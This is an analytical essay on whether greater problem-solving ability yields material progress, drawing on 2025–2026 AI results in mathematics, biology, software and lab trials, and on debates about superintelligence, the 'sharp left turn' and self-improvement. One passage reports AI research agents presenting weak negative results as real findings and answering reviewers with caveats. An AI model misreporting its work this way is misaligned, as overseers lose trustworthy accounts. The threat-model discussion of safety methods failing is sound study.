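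Even with a proper scale, many different curves would fit the human data equally well. Each step in ability might always bring the same gain. Gains might also shrink to nothing slightly above the best humans, because further progress would have to wait for experiments and construction, or they might suddenly grow. A cohort study of chimpanzees would presumably find that the cleverer ones caught more termites, but no statistician could have used that relationship to predict metalworking.

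Many of the rewards in these studies are also relative. The top 1% of earners would still be only 1% if everyone became more able, and universities would not double the number of professorships if applicants were twice as clever. Some of what an able person gains is therefore someone else's loss, and data on individuals cannot separate that part from the new knowledge and products that leave everyone better off.

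Even among humans, the slope between ability and achievement varies, because it depends on what society lets people do with their ability. It was nearly flat for the brightest girls in Terman's study who might have wanted a doctorate, and steep for boys with the same scores. Among Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1991, the link between test scores and education weakened over time.

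## What capable AI systems have changed so far

The recent history of AI partly tests what would happen if problem-solving ability rose quickly across a whole economy, which test scores can't show. Since 2024, AI systems have become much better at solving problems, while firms, journals, hospitals and governments have changed slowly. If a shortage of problem-solving was holding back progress, finished results should already be growing faster, at least in fields where most of the work is thinking.

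AI systems have quickly become more capable in mathematics. In October 2025, a manager at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that its model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that the owner of a website about these problems had missed. But in May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved one of Erdős's conjectures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later reported ten more results on long-standing problems. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have also announced mathematical advances.

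The test is imperfect because a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A firm that starts using one gets both faster reasoning and easier access to what other people know, and any gain could come from either.

### Hundreds of theorems at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, grouped into 372 families of related papers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answers one problem, the model produced results that OpenAI judged significant for about one problem in eleven.

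Some of the claims are very large. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, would lower that bound to 1/2. Another manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems.

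Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Together these make up about 2% of the manuscripts. That figure covers only mistakes the company found in its own audit, before other mathematicians had time to read much, so it is not an error rate. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which relays reports by Retraction Watch and Nature, adds that about half of the results were published without full verification, by the company's own account. The independent panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the results.

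Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. A proof that passes is very unlikely to contain a sign error. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, since a mistake in one definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one.

They also have to understand the argument. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarises an article in The Conversation about a senior mathematician who tried to read a manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal reviewer.

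AI has sped up finding proofs much more than checking them. Most results in OpenAI's collection of 722 math manuscripts took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro each, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. At three hours per manuscript, the whole collection would have taken about 2,200 hours. If a specialist needed only one 40-hour week to check each manuscript, checking them all would take almost 29,000 hours, or about 15 working years.

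Mathematics is still the best evidence that more problem-solving ability produces more results. If the half that OpenAI says it verified holds up, one evaluation will have produced well over a hundred families of new results. But a new theorem is not material progress, and even a useful one can take decades to affect what people build.

In September OpenAI had also claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accuse OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, which the company denies. If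 they are right, the model's work relied partly on knowledge that other people had already built up.

### Who found the enzyme system?

There is a similar dispute about the first result from the new biology laboratory at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude made the discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

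Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* describes how about 950 agents, copies of Claude that carry out long tasks on their own, searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed such a gene in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a string of repeated pieces of DNA. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool.

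Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why language models suit this kind of search. Ordinary software sorts sequences by features researchers chose in advance, so it misses any oddity they did not think of. A human expert would notice the oddity but can't read billions of sequences. The agents' records show that Claude picked out the repeats while examining the DNA directly.

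The enzyme was already known from earlier studies. Anthropic claims only the repeats and a second protein as new, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Nobody knows what the second protein or the whole system does. Human scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments, and the paper has not yet passed peer review.

Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matches the team's work (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The team had studied the enzyme system for four years, using Anthropic's models for the last three, but had not published its findings. He asks whether Claude worked out the answer for itself or partly drew on what his team had typed in. Anthropic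 replies that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system, that it did not train Claude on users' input, and that its biologists cannot see records of that input. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet includes both accounts in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, its summary of the original New York Times report.

Anthropic's records show how the agent came across the repeats, but not what the model had learned in training. An outside auditor could search the training data for the Copenhagen group's unpublished findings, which would be a better test than relying on either side's account.

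Even if Claude had no help, human researchers seem to have been close behind it or ahead of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that a team at Stanford has independently described a comparable but distinct system. This looks like the simultaneous inventions that Ogburn and Thomas collected. The agents took 21 hours to do a search that would take an expert weeks or months, but they may have brought the discovery itself forward by only a short time.

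### From code to customers

The effects of AI are easier to follow in software, because developers record each stage of their work. They save changes in small batches called commits, then group these into a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before the code is added to the product. Eventually the team publishes a release.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They studied three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier, since many people who appeared not to use AI in the current year were probably using it privately. With all three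 kinds of tool, the cumulative effects were:

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at every step towards the customer. Developers may adopt an agent because they are about to start a big project, which would exaggerate the effect. But Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and found no similar jump when developers adopted coding tools that don't use AI, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. It also could not easily explain why the effect fades between writing code and releasing it.

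To see what happened after release, the researchers counted new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. From mid-2025, the number of new apps rose sharply on two of the four and more mildly on Google Play, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them; the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't depend on users discovering it.

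The same pattern appears in books. Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 802 of the company's developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. This figure overstates the effect of AI because it includes the effects of whatever else changed at the company. The study's preferred estimate, 1.46 times, comes from comparing each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month.

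The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The additional pull requests were more often new features or bug fixes than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured whether customers valued the new features, and the company was an exceptionally favourable setting, with no limit on developers' AI spending.

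Human reviewers could not keep up. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled much of the gap. The share of changes the company had to reverse did not rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse, but this measure misses slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands any more.

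Other estimates are smaller. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions (small units of code) in the United States, and that this had raised developers' output by 3.6%. An earlier randomised trial, which He and colleagues cite, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI. Tools have improved since then, and the effects also vary with the kind of work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by about 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and chance could explain the smaller figure.

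### Profits

Outside software, company accounts are one of the few places where a general effect of AI might show up. So far, many more firms report using AI than report any effect on profits.

That is what one would expect if AI were spreading faster than it paid off, but the number of firms reporting an effect on profit is a crude measure. A firm counts once whether AI adds 0.1% or 20% to its profit, so the total effect could grow even if the number of firms did not. Real progress can also leave profits unchanged. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may pass the savings on to customers as lower prices.

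### Beginners in a laboratory

Knowing what to do is only part of doing physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a series of biology tasks. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Neither group received any training in laboratory technique beyond safety.

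Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three main tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though that gap was just small enough to be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. People can probably learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like more easily from video than from text.

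The trial's headline result is much less conclusive than it appears. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before getting stuck.

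Some failures came from the models' bad advice rather than the users' lack of manual skill. When the task was to assemble DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and beginners could not tell. These mid-2025 models are now well out of date. A newer model might make fewer such mistakes, but its users would still have to learn how to handle the cells.

Novices in the internet group who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning did better at growing cells. The pattern in the AI group was similar, but too uncertain to rule out chance. So individual intelligence may have helped even with a hands-on task, while access to an AI system with much more biological knowledge made little clear difference.

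Yoon and colleagues mention AI systems that have proposed drug candidates with promising laboratory results. These candidates still have to be tested in patients, however intelligent the system that proposed them, and a trial of a treatment for a disease that progresses slowly has to last long enough for untreated patients to get worse.

### AI agents as researchers

Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so an agent can carry out nearly every step itself. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could manage a whole project. The study took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for experiments. The human researchers who wrote the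 papers then graded the agents' results like conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, and the directions they proposed closely resembled those of the original authors. But both of the agents' papers were clearly rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for using the model unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

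A study of two papers can't establish how often agents fail. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two members of the team, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, are known for arguing that AI will spread slowly. But a second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways, and the team released the experts' reviews for others to judge.

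The agents were short of the judgement needed to tell whether a dataset is good enough or when to start again. That judgement would count as intelligence on either of the definitions used so far, which makes these failures different from a shortage of reviewers or a slow clinical trial. The need for judgement may also explain part of the contrast with mathematics, where the question is fixed in advance and a computer can often check whether a proof is valid. Progress has been fastest on problems where success is easy to check, but in a lot of useful work it is hard to check.

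### Slow adoption or the wrong shortage

AI has greatly increased some kinds of intellectual output, but its effects on what people use or earn look much smaller. This may be because people and organisations need time to adapt, or because they were limited by something other than a shortage of problem-solving.

The best evidence that the gains from AI take time comes from the software company. Its developers produced only about 12% more when they began using AI, but about twice as much after nine months. He and colleagues compare this delay with that of the computers firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only once firms had reorganised their work and trained their staff. But the AI models also improved during those nine months. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of new models from that of experience, but failed, because an invented model launch in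 August 2025 appeared to raise output as much as the real launches did.

The GitHub figures fit the second explanation better. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25. At that value, if AI-written code becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, developers use only about 2.5% more of it for each hour of human work. People need code and review in nearly fixed proportions, so a large increase in code is worth little without more reviewers.

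Better tools don't seem to have loosened this limit so far. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. On a logarithmic scale, which suits effects that multiply, the rise in releases was about 31% as large as the rise in commits. For all three generations of tools together, the figure is about 25%. These estimates are too rough to show that the limit has tightened, but they give no sign that a larger share of the output from more capable tools reaches release. Releases still rose with each generation, so the added capability was of some use.

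Human review holds up releases, but that doesn't prove intelligence is plentiful, because review is also intellectual work. If AI systems became good enough for companies to trust them with it, the shortage of reviewers might disappear, and the company that He and colleagues studied has already moved in that direction. A patient's recovery time and a customer's limited attention are harder to overcome, because better reviewers would not change them.

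Several kinds of data would help to separate the two explanations:

- **Years of results from one unchanged model.** If firms kept using the same model and their final output went on rising, better models could not be the reason, and the case for slow adoption would be much stronger.
- **A longer record of the new apps.** Three months is a short time to find an audience. If the apps launched in 2025 catch up with earlier ones after two or three years, people were slow to discover them. If they don't, most of them were probably not worth discovering.
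- **A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models.** It would need many more participants. Giving some of them a human instructor would show whether they lacked information or hands-on practice.

The most informative study would be an experiment in which a large company randomly assigned its teams to get a more capable model, extra reviewers and testers, both, or neither. For at least two years, the company would measure what customers used and paid for, rather than count pull requests. If the better model alone raised those figures from the start, problem-solving was scarce after all. If it raised them only after a year or so, adoption was slow. If it helped only the teams that also got more reviewers, review was scarce. If neither change made a difference, the company was probably short of customers or of good ideas about what to build.

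## What human history can and cannot predict about a more capable system

No AI system in use so far is a superintelligence, so we can't predict what one would do from the record of deployed AI. Writers often use the analogy that AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. Humans decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests, and the chimpanzees don't know that anyone is deciding. If the analogy holds, a more capable AI would have similar power over us, and we would understand its plans about as well as chimpanzees understand ours.

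### A sample of one

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post that describes itself as "underinformed musings", asks whether the cleverer species dominates in pairs other than humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the lions and leopards they live alongside, but they don't control the forest, and leopards sometimes kill them. The post identifies no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in a place dominates the rest. So humans may have crossed some special divide, and we don't know whether there is another above us.

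We also can't tell from the human case alone which of our differences from chimpanzees mattered for material progress. Human brains are three or four times as large, but humans also have grammatical language, cumulative culture, nimbler hands and a far larger population. These five differences changed together and reinforced each other, so almost any mixture of them could explain the one case we have.

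A few experiments have changed one cause at a time. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home like a child, and after years of training she could say about four words. Her throat was part of the problem, but a human upbringing does not turn a chimpanzee into a human. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, takes the idea further by imagining chimpanzees that pass skills directly from brain to brain. He doubts they would understand linear algebra even after a million years.

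Most of the gap in power between humans and chimpanzees, however, opened while human brains hardly changed, so the distance between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer greatly exaggerates what a better brain does by itself. David Chapman's book *Better without AI*, quoted by a commenter under the forum post, is right about this timing but overstates it. It argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through culture. But people had fire, and had crossed open sea to Australia, tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed.

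A more capable AI wouldn't necessarily have to wait the 290,000 years that humans did. Early humans had to build up their knowledge from almost nothing, while a new AI system starts with libraries, chip factories and a power grid.

### Steps that nobody can take twice

Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, objects that the two largest differences between humans and chimpanzees were steps from nothing to something. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language and, in his view, no cumulative technology. A species that already has physics can make its predictions more accurate, but it can't repeat the step from having no physics to having some. He also thinks we could understand a future AI in general terms, because it would still be subject to physics, economics and game theory. He quotes Robin Hanson's point that goldfish don't understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans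 can, and already know a good deal about minds.

A general understanding of a more capable system is not much protection against it. A club chess player knows the rules and can see roughly what a grandmaster is trying to do, but still loses.

Vinding uses chess himself to attack a popular picture in which a chimpanzee scores 60 for intelligence, the village idiot 90 and Einstein 100, with future AI hundreds of points above them all. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. Against an opponent rated D points higher, a player's expected score per game is

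1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

A beginner at chess has a rating of about 300. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3,600. By those estimates, the human range is more than three times as wide as the gap between Carlsen and perfect play. Computers needed over four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating novices in the 1950s to beating Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997.

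Recent versions of Stockfish, a free chess program, are already rated around 3,600 or higher on computer-chess enthusiasts' lists. The estimated ceiling may therefore be too low, although those ratings come from games between programs and aren't on quite the same scale as Carlsen's. The best programs draw most of their games with each other from the normal starting position, so they may well be close to perfect play.

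This is good evidence that the range of human ability can be wide. But with a gap of 718 points, Carlsen would score about 1.6 points in every 100 games, so a system only slightly above the human range by this measure would still beat the best human almost every time. Perfect play also sets a ceiling in chess, while nobody knows where the ceiling is for designing drugs or running a company. And crossing the human range doesn't always take decades. In mathematics, AI went from looking up published solutions to claiming hundreds of new results within about a year.

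Yudkowsky had already considered the argument about unrepeatable steps. He writes that in a sense every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains keep coming. He accepts that humans crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, but doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way past it. People still need years of schooling to pass on skills, and some of the best minds cannot teach what made them good. Machines that could copy a skill perfectly would be much further past the threshold.

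He also gives the best reply to this. Going from no accumulated knowledge to a little may have brought most of the benefit, in which case perfect copying would add much less than the first crude speech did. Against that reply, he cites the printing press, which came thousands of years after writing and seems to have done more for growth than writing had. The European cities that got presses early grew faster. That is some reason to think better ways of passing on knowledge were still worth a lot in 1500, though it is little evidence of whether they are today.

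### When learning outlives the learner

Some AI researchers predict a "sharp left turn", a moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly leap in many fields at once and the methods that kept it safe stop working. They cite human history as a precedent, because evolution improved brains slowly for millions of years and then human abilities exploded. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, offers an explanation of that explosion that would not apply to AI:

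1. An animal learns all its life. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation.
2. When the animal dies, nearly all of this learning disappears. Only its genes carry on, and evolution adjusts those once per generation.
3. Culture lets some of the learning survive. If even one part in 10,000 gets through, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

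On this account, human progress sped up because culture began to preserve what brains were already learning quickly, not because brains suddenly became much better. AI developers lose far less of what their systems learn, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of evolving millions of short-lived ones. Pope therefore sees no comparable gain for AI to make by preserving more of it. He still thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research or collect their own training data, for example by running rapid cycles of biology experiments, but he expects a smaller jump than the one culture gave humans.

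In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Pope's two routes closely resemble what humans did when they worked out how to teach each other and what to teach. He also objects to the word "no" in Pope's title. He argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, people would surely have treated that as evidence that AI would improve steadily too, so the sudden rise that did happen must be some evidence that AI could improve suddenly.

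Pope answered in terms of probability. Human history is evidence for a general tendency to leap only if humans were less likely to leap without one, and he thinks culture made their leap almost certain either way. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. Let p be the probability someone gave to the general tendency beforehand, and q the chance that humans would have leapt without it. If the tendency makes a leap certain, the probability afterwards is

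p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If p is 20% and q is 1, as Pope thinks, the probability stays at 20%. If q is 0.1, it rises to 71%. Someone who gives Pope's explanation even odds, and would otherwise put q at 0.1, should use a q of 0.55, which gives 31%. So Mowshowitz is right that the human case is evidence unless Pope's explanation is certain, but it may be quite weak.

There are reasons to doubt the explanation. Many animals already pass things on without genes, by teaching, imitating or, in the case of beavers, leaving dams for the next generation. If the ability to pass on more learning were enough to set off explosive progress, natural selection should have expanded it in more species. The bumblebees and chimpanzees in the 2024 experiments could also copy things they couldn't invent, so a limited ability to copy wasn't all that held them back. The decisive change may have been language, which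 is less a way to pass on more learning than a code that becomes useful once enough of it is in place. That kind of change can happen suddenly, and nobody knows whether AI has one ahead of it.

AI also keeps only part of what it learns. A model absorbs an enormous written record in training, but it mostly doesn't keep what it works out afterwards. Mowshowitz cites a comment by the researcher Steven Byrnes that language models, unlike people, could not learn autonomously. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still lists continual learning among the practical weaknesses of AI models. If a model finds a better method for one customer on Monday, it won't have it on Tuesday unless somebody stores the method and gives it back. If developers solve this, much of the learning that is now lost would accumulate, which is close to what Pope says happened to humans. The jump might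 be much smaller than the human one, because the models have already learned so much from us.

### What each explanation predicts for AI

AI systems can have culture, and in some ways they are better suited to it than people are. This is a problem for the argument, common among people who credit culture for human success, that AI will be weaker than its enthusiasts expect.

| If humans owe their success mainly to | AI should gain most from |
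|---|---|
| Individual minds | Better reasoning in each system |
| Accumulated knowledge | Keeping and sharing what every copy learns |
| Numbers and contact | More copies, higher speed and a variety of approaches |
| Institutions | Rules for dividing work and checking it |
| Energy | Power stations, chips and machines |

*From AGI to ASI*, by Legg, Hutter and others, describes how humans became more capable through genes, culture and cooperation. Human genes change slowly, but engineers can rewrite an AI system's code in an afternoon. Culture spreads through speech and books, which leave a lot out, but a digital system can copy itself exactly, including its memories. Identical copies can also share the changes each acquires in training. Cooperation frees people to specialise. Even with all the right books, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt for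 his food.

A large group of people can only partly make up for a lack of individual talent, because people can't copy talent. In 1999 Kasparov played chess over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. The World played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky points out that a team of AI systems could have copied the chess skill of its best member into all the others.

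*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates how quickly the number of artificial researchers could grow. On the trends it describes, the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many equally good copies every year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If AI did 1% as much research as humans in some year, it would do about a quarter as much as humans a year later and about six times as much as humans the year after that.

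That sum assumes that the trends continue and that the 25th copy is as useful as the first, which it may not be. If duplicated effort puts the exponent λ in the idea-production equation at one half, 25 times as many researchers get only five times as much done. Copies of one model are likely to have the same blind spots, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much a group of near-identical models gains from working together. Still, they calculate that AI would need only a little over a year, at constant cost, to match the 18-fold increase in researchers that chip-making has needed since the 1970s. This applies only to the thinking part of research, since the extra researchers would still need laboratories.

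Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go furthest in combining a cultural view of the past with high expectations of AI. They argue that language, writing and bureaucracy each created a new social unit that could think better than its members, and they expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents. They also report that AI models rewarded only for correct answers began to write out debates between several viewpoints as they reasoned. This finding supports the value of varied viewpoints, but it also suggests that one system can supply them all, which fits poorly with their claim that no single great mind will emerge. Their reading of the past also relies on the example of a single species, humans, as the chimpanzee analogy does.

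Vinding draws a more cautious lesson from much the same history. Because humans advanced through a network of people and tools, he thinks it unlikely that one AI system will suddenly far surpass everyone else. That is reasonable, but it concerns how widely progress would be spread, and total progress could still be fast.

The cultural view suggests one possible weakness in AI systems. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, suspects that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. *From AGI to ASI* considers a modern model trained only on science from before Newton, and judges it highly improbable that the model would derive general relativity. That seems right, but no individual in 1600 could have done it either. Humanity needed three centuries and many telescopes, so a fairer test would give a large population of such models their own instruments and plenty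 of time.

### Returns to thinking

If AI systems can improve AI systems, the size of each improvement matters less than whether it leads to another one just as large. Yudkowsky explains this with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that split a uranium atom released others, and k was the average number that went on to cause further splits. The reaction died out when k was below 1, but at 1.0006, the value in Chicago, it doubled every two minutes. He uses the same terms to describe three futures for AI, in which self-improvement fizzles, adds steadily to economic growth, or explodes.

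If the first round of research makes AI researchers twice as good, and each later round brings half the percentage gain of the one before, they improve by 100%, then 50%, then 25%, and level off at about 4.8 times their starting ability. If every round doubles their ability, they are about 1,000 times as good after ten rounds. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the photocopier as a real example of gains that faded. It presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next photocopier, but the effect died out almost at once. For AI software, they put the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even, because in several areas of computing, doubling the research effort has more than doubled the efficiency of the software.

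Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns comes from human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long for each further improvement in the brain. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had been worth little, brains would have shrunk to save food as they became more efficient. Instead, they grew. He compares this to cheap, efficient lamps, which can lead people to spend more on lighting in total because light has become better value.

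This is decent evidence that better brains helped our ancestors survive and have children, which is different from helping them build things. The growth also stopped, and Yudkowsky concedes that the returns may have levelled off since.

A stronger objection is that a mind improving itself has to know whether it has succeeded. Natural selection tested every change on animals over their whole lives. A self-improving AI system needs a quick and reliable test of general ability, and nobody has one that works above the human level. Genewein and colleagues consider the lack of such a test one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement, alongside the cost of ever larger experiments. Good tests exist for chess and formal proofs, so self-improvement could go much further in those fields than in fields like management or medicine.

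The economic record doesn't settle the dispute, because people have never been able to redesign their own brains. Research has become harder over time, which is consistent with self-improvement fizzling out but doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

### Thinking and waiting

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei asks what else a task needs besides intelligence, and lists five things that limit the marginal returns to it:

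- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells divide and people answer letters at their own pace.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ideas but few accelerators to test them with.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful mind could predict them only a little further ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and fear can all stop a technology that works.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

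He nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, because he thinks that, given time, intelligence finds ways around most of these limits, such as by designing better experiments or building faster instruments. This is also the best reply to anyone who treats the limits as fixed.

Yudkowsky's argument that thinking is often what limits research already is persuasive up to a point. Astronomers schedule every minute on a large telescope, so thinking twice as fast would help them little. But most laboratories close at night. He reasons that they would keep their equipment running if it were the limit, so in most fields the researchers must be the limit. Researchers also carry samples, clean glassware and repair pumps, though, so a laboratory that closes at night may be short of manual labor as much as of thinking.

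One of his predictions can be partly checked. He wrote in 2013 that if someone could predict the folded shapes of proteins by thought alone, molecular factories were likely to follow very soon. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has for several years predicted the shapes of most known proteins with useful accuracy, but no such factories exist. He had a superintelligence in mind, which AlphaFold is not, but going from knowing a protein's shape to building a machine evidently takes longer than he suggested.

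The effect of a bottleneck is easy to calculate. Suppose it takes ten years to develop a drug, six for thinking and four for trials. If AI makes the thinking s times as fast, the project takes

6/s + 4 years.

If a ten-year project consists of six years of thinking and four years of other work, thinking ten times as fast cuts it to 4.6 years. Even instant thinking would cut it only to four years, making the project two and a half times as fast.

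But most drug candidates fail, and better thinking can also improve the choice of what to test. Suppose a company develops one candidate after another until one works, and each takes the full time:

| | 1 candidate in 10 works | 1 candidate in 2 works |
|---|---|---|
| Human-speed thinking (10 years each) | 100 years per successful drug | 20 years |
| Instant thinking (4 years each) | 40 years | 8 years |

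Better choice alone makes the company five times as fast, which is twice the benefit of instant thinking. The two together make it 12.5 times as fast, even though each trial still takes four years. (Real trials of bad drugs often stop early, so these figures exaggerate the waiting.)

Running trials side by side also helps. If one candidate in ten works, testing ten at once gives a 65% chance of at least one success after four years, but it costs ten times as much and needs ten times as many patients. Good judgement also makes parallel trials much cheaper, because if one candidate in two works, testing three at once gives an 88% chance.

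None of this brings the time below four years. To shorten it further, researchers would need to run the stages of a trial at the same time or find an early sign, such as a change in the blood after six months, that reliably shows whether a patient will recover years later. A more intelligent system might spot such a sign in old records. Proving that the sign is reliable for a new kind of drug would probably take at least one full-length trial.

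The speed-up will therefore vary a lot between fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the most in mathematics and computer science and much less in drug development and particle physics. A single figure for how much AI speeds up science would hide these differences.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that people worry too much about how intelligent AI is and too little about its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. Power depends on a system's money, machines and permissions as well as its capability, which is what it can do in tests. Modern humans have nearly the same bodies and brains as people of 10,000 years ago but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. A system that can design a perfect bridge still depends on people who can refuse to give it a site, a budget or a construction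 crew.

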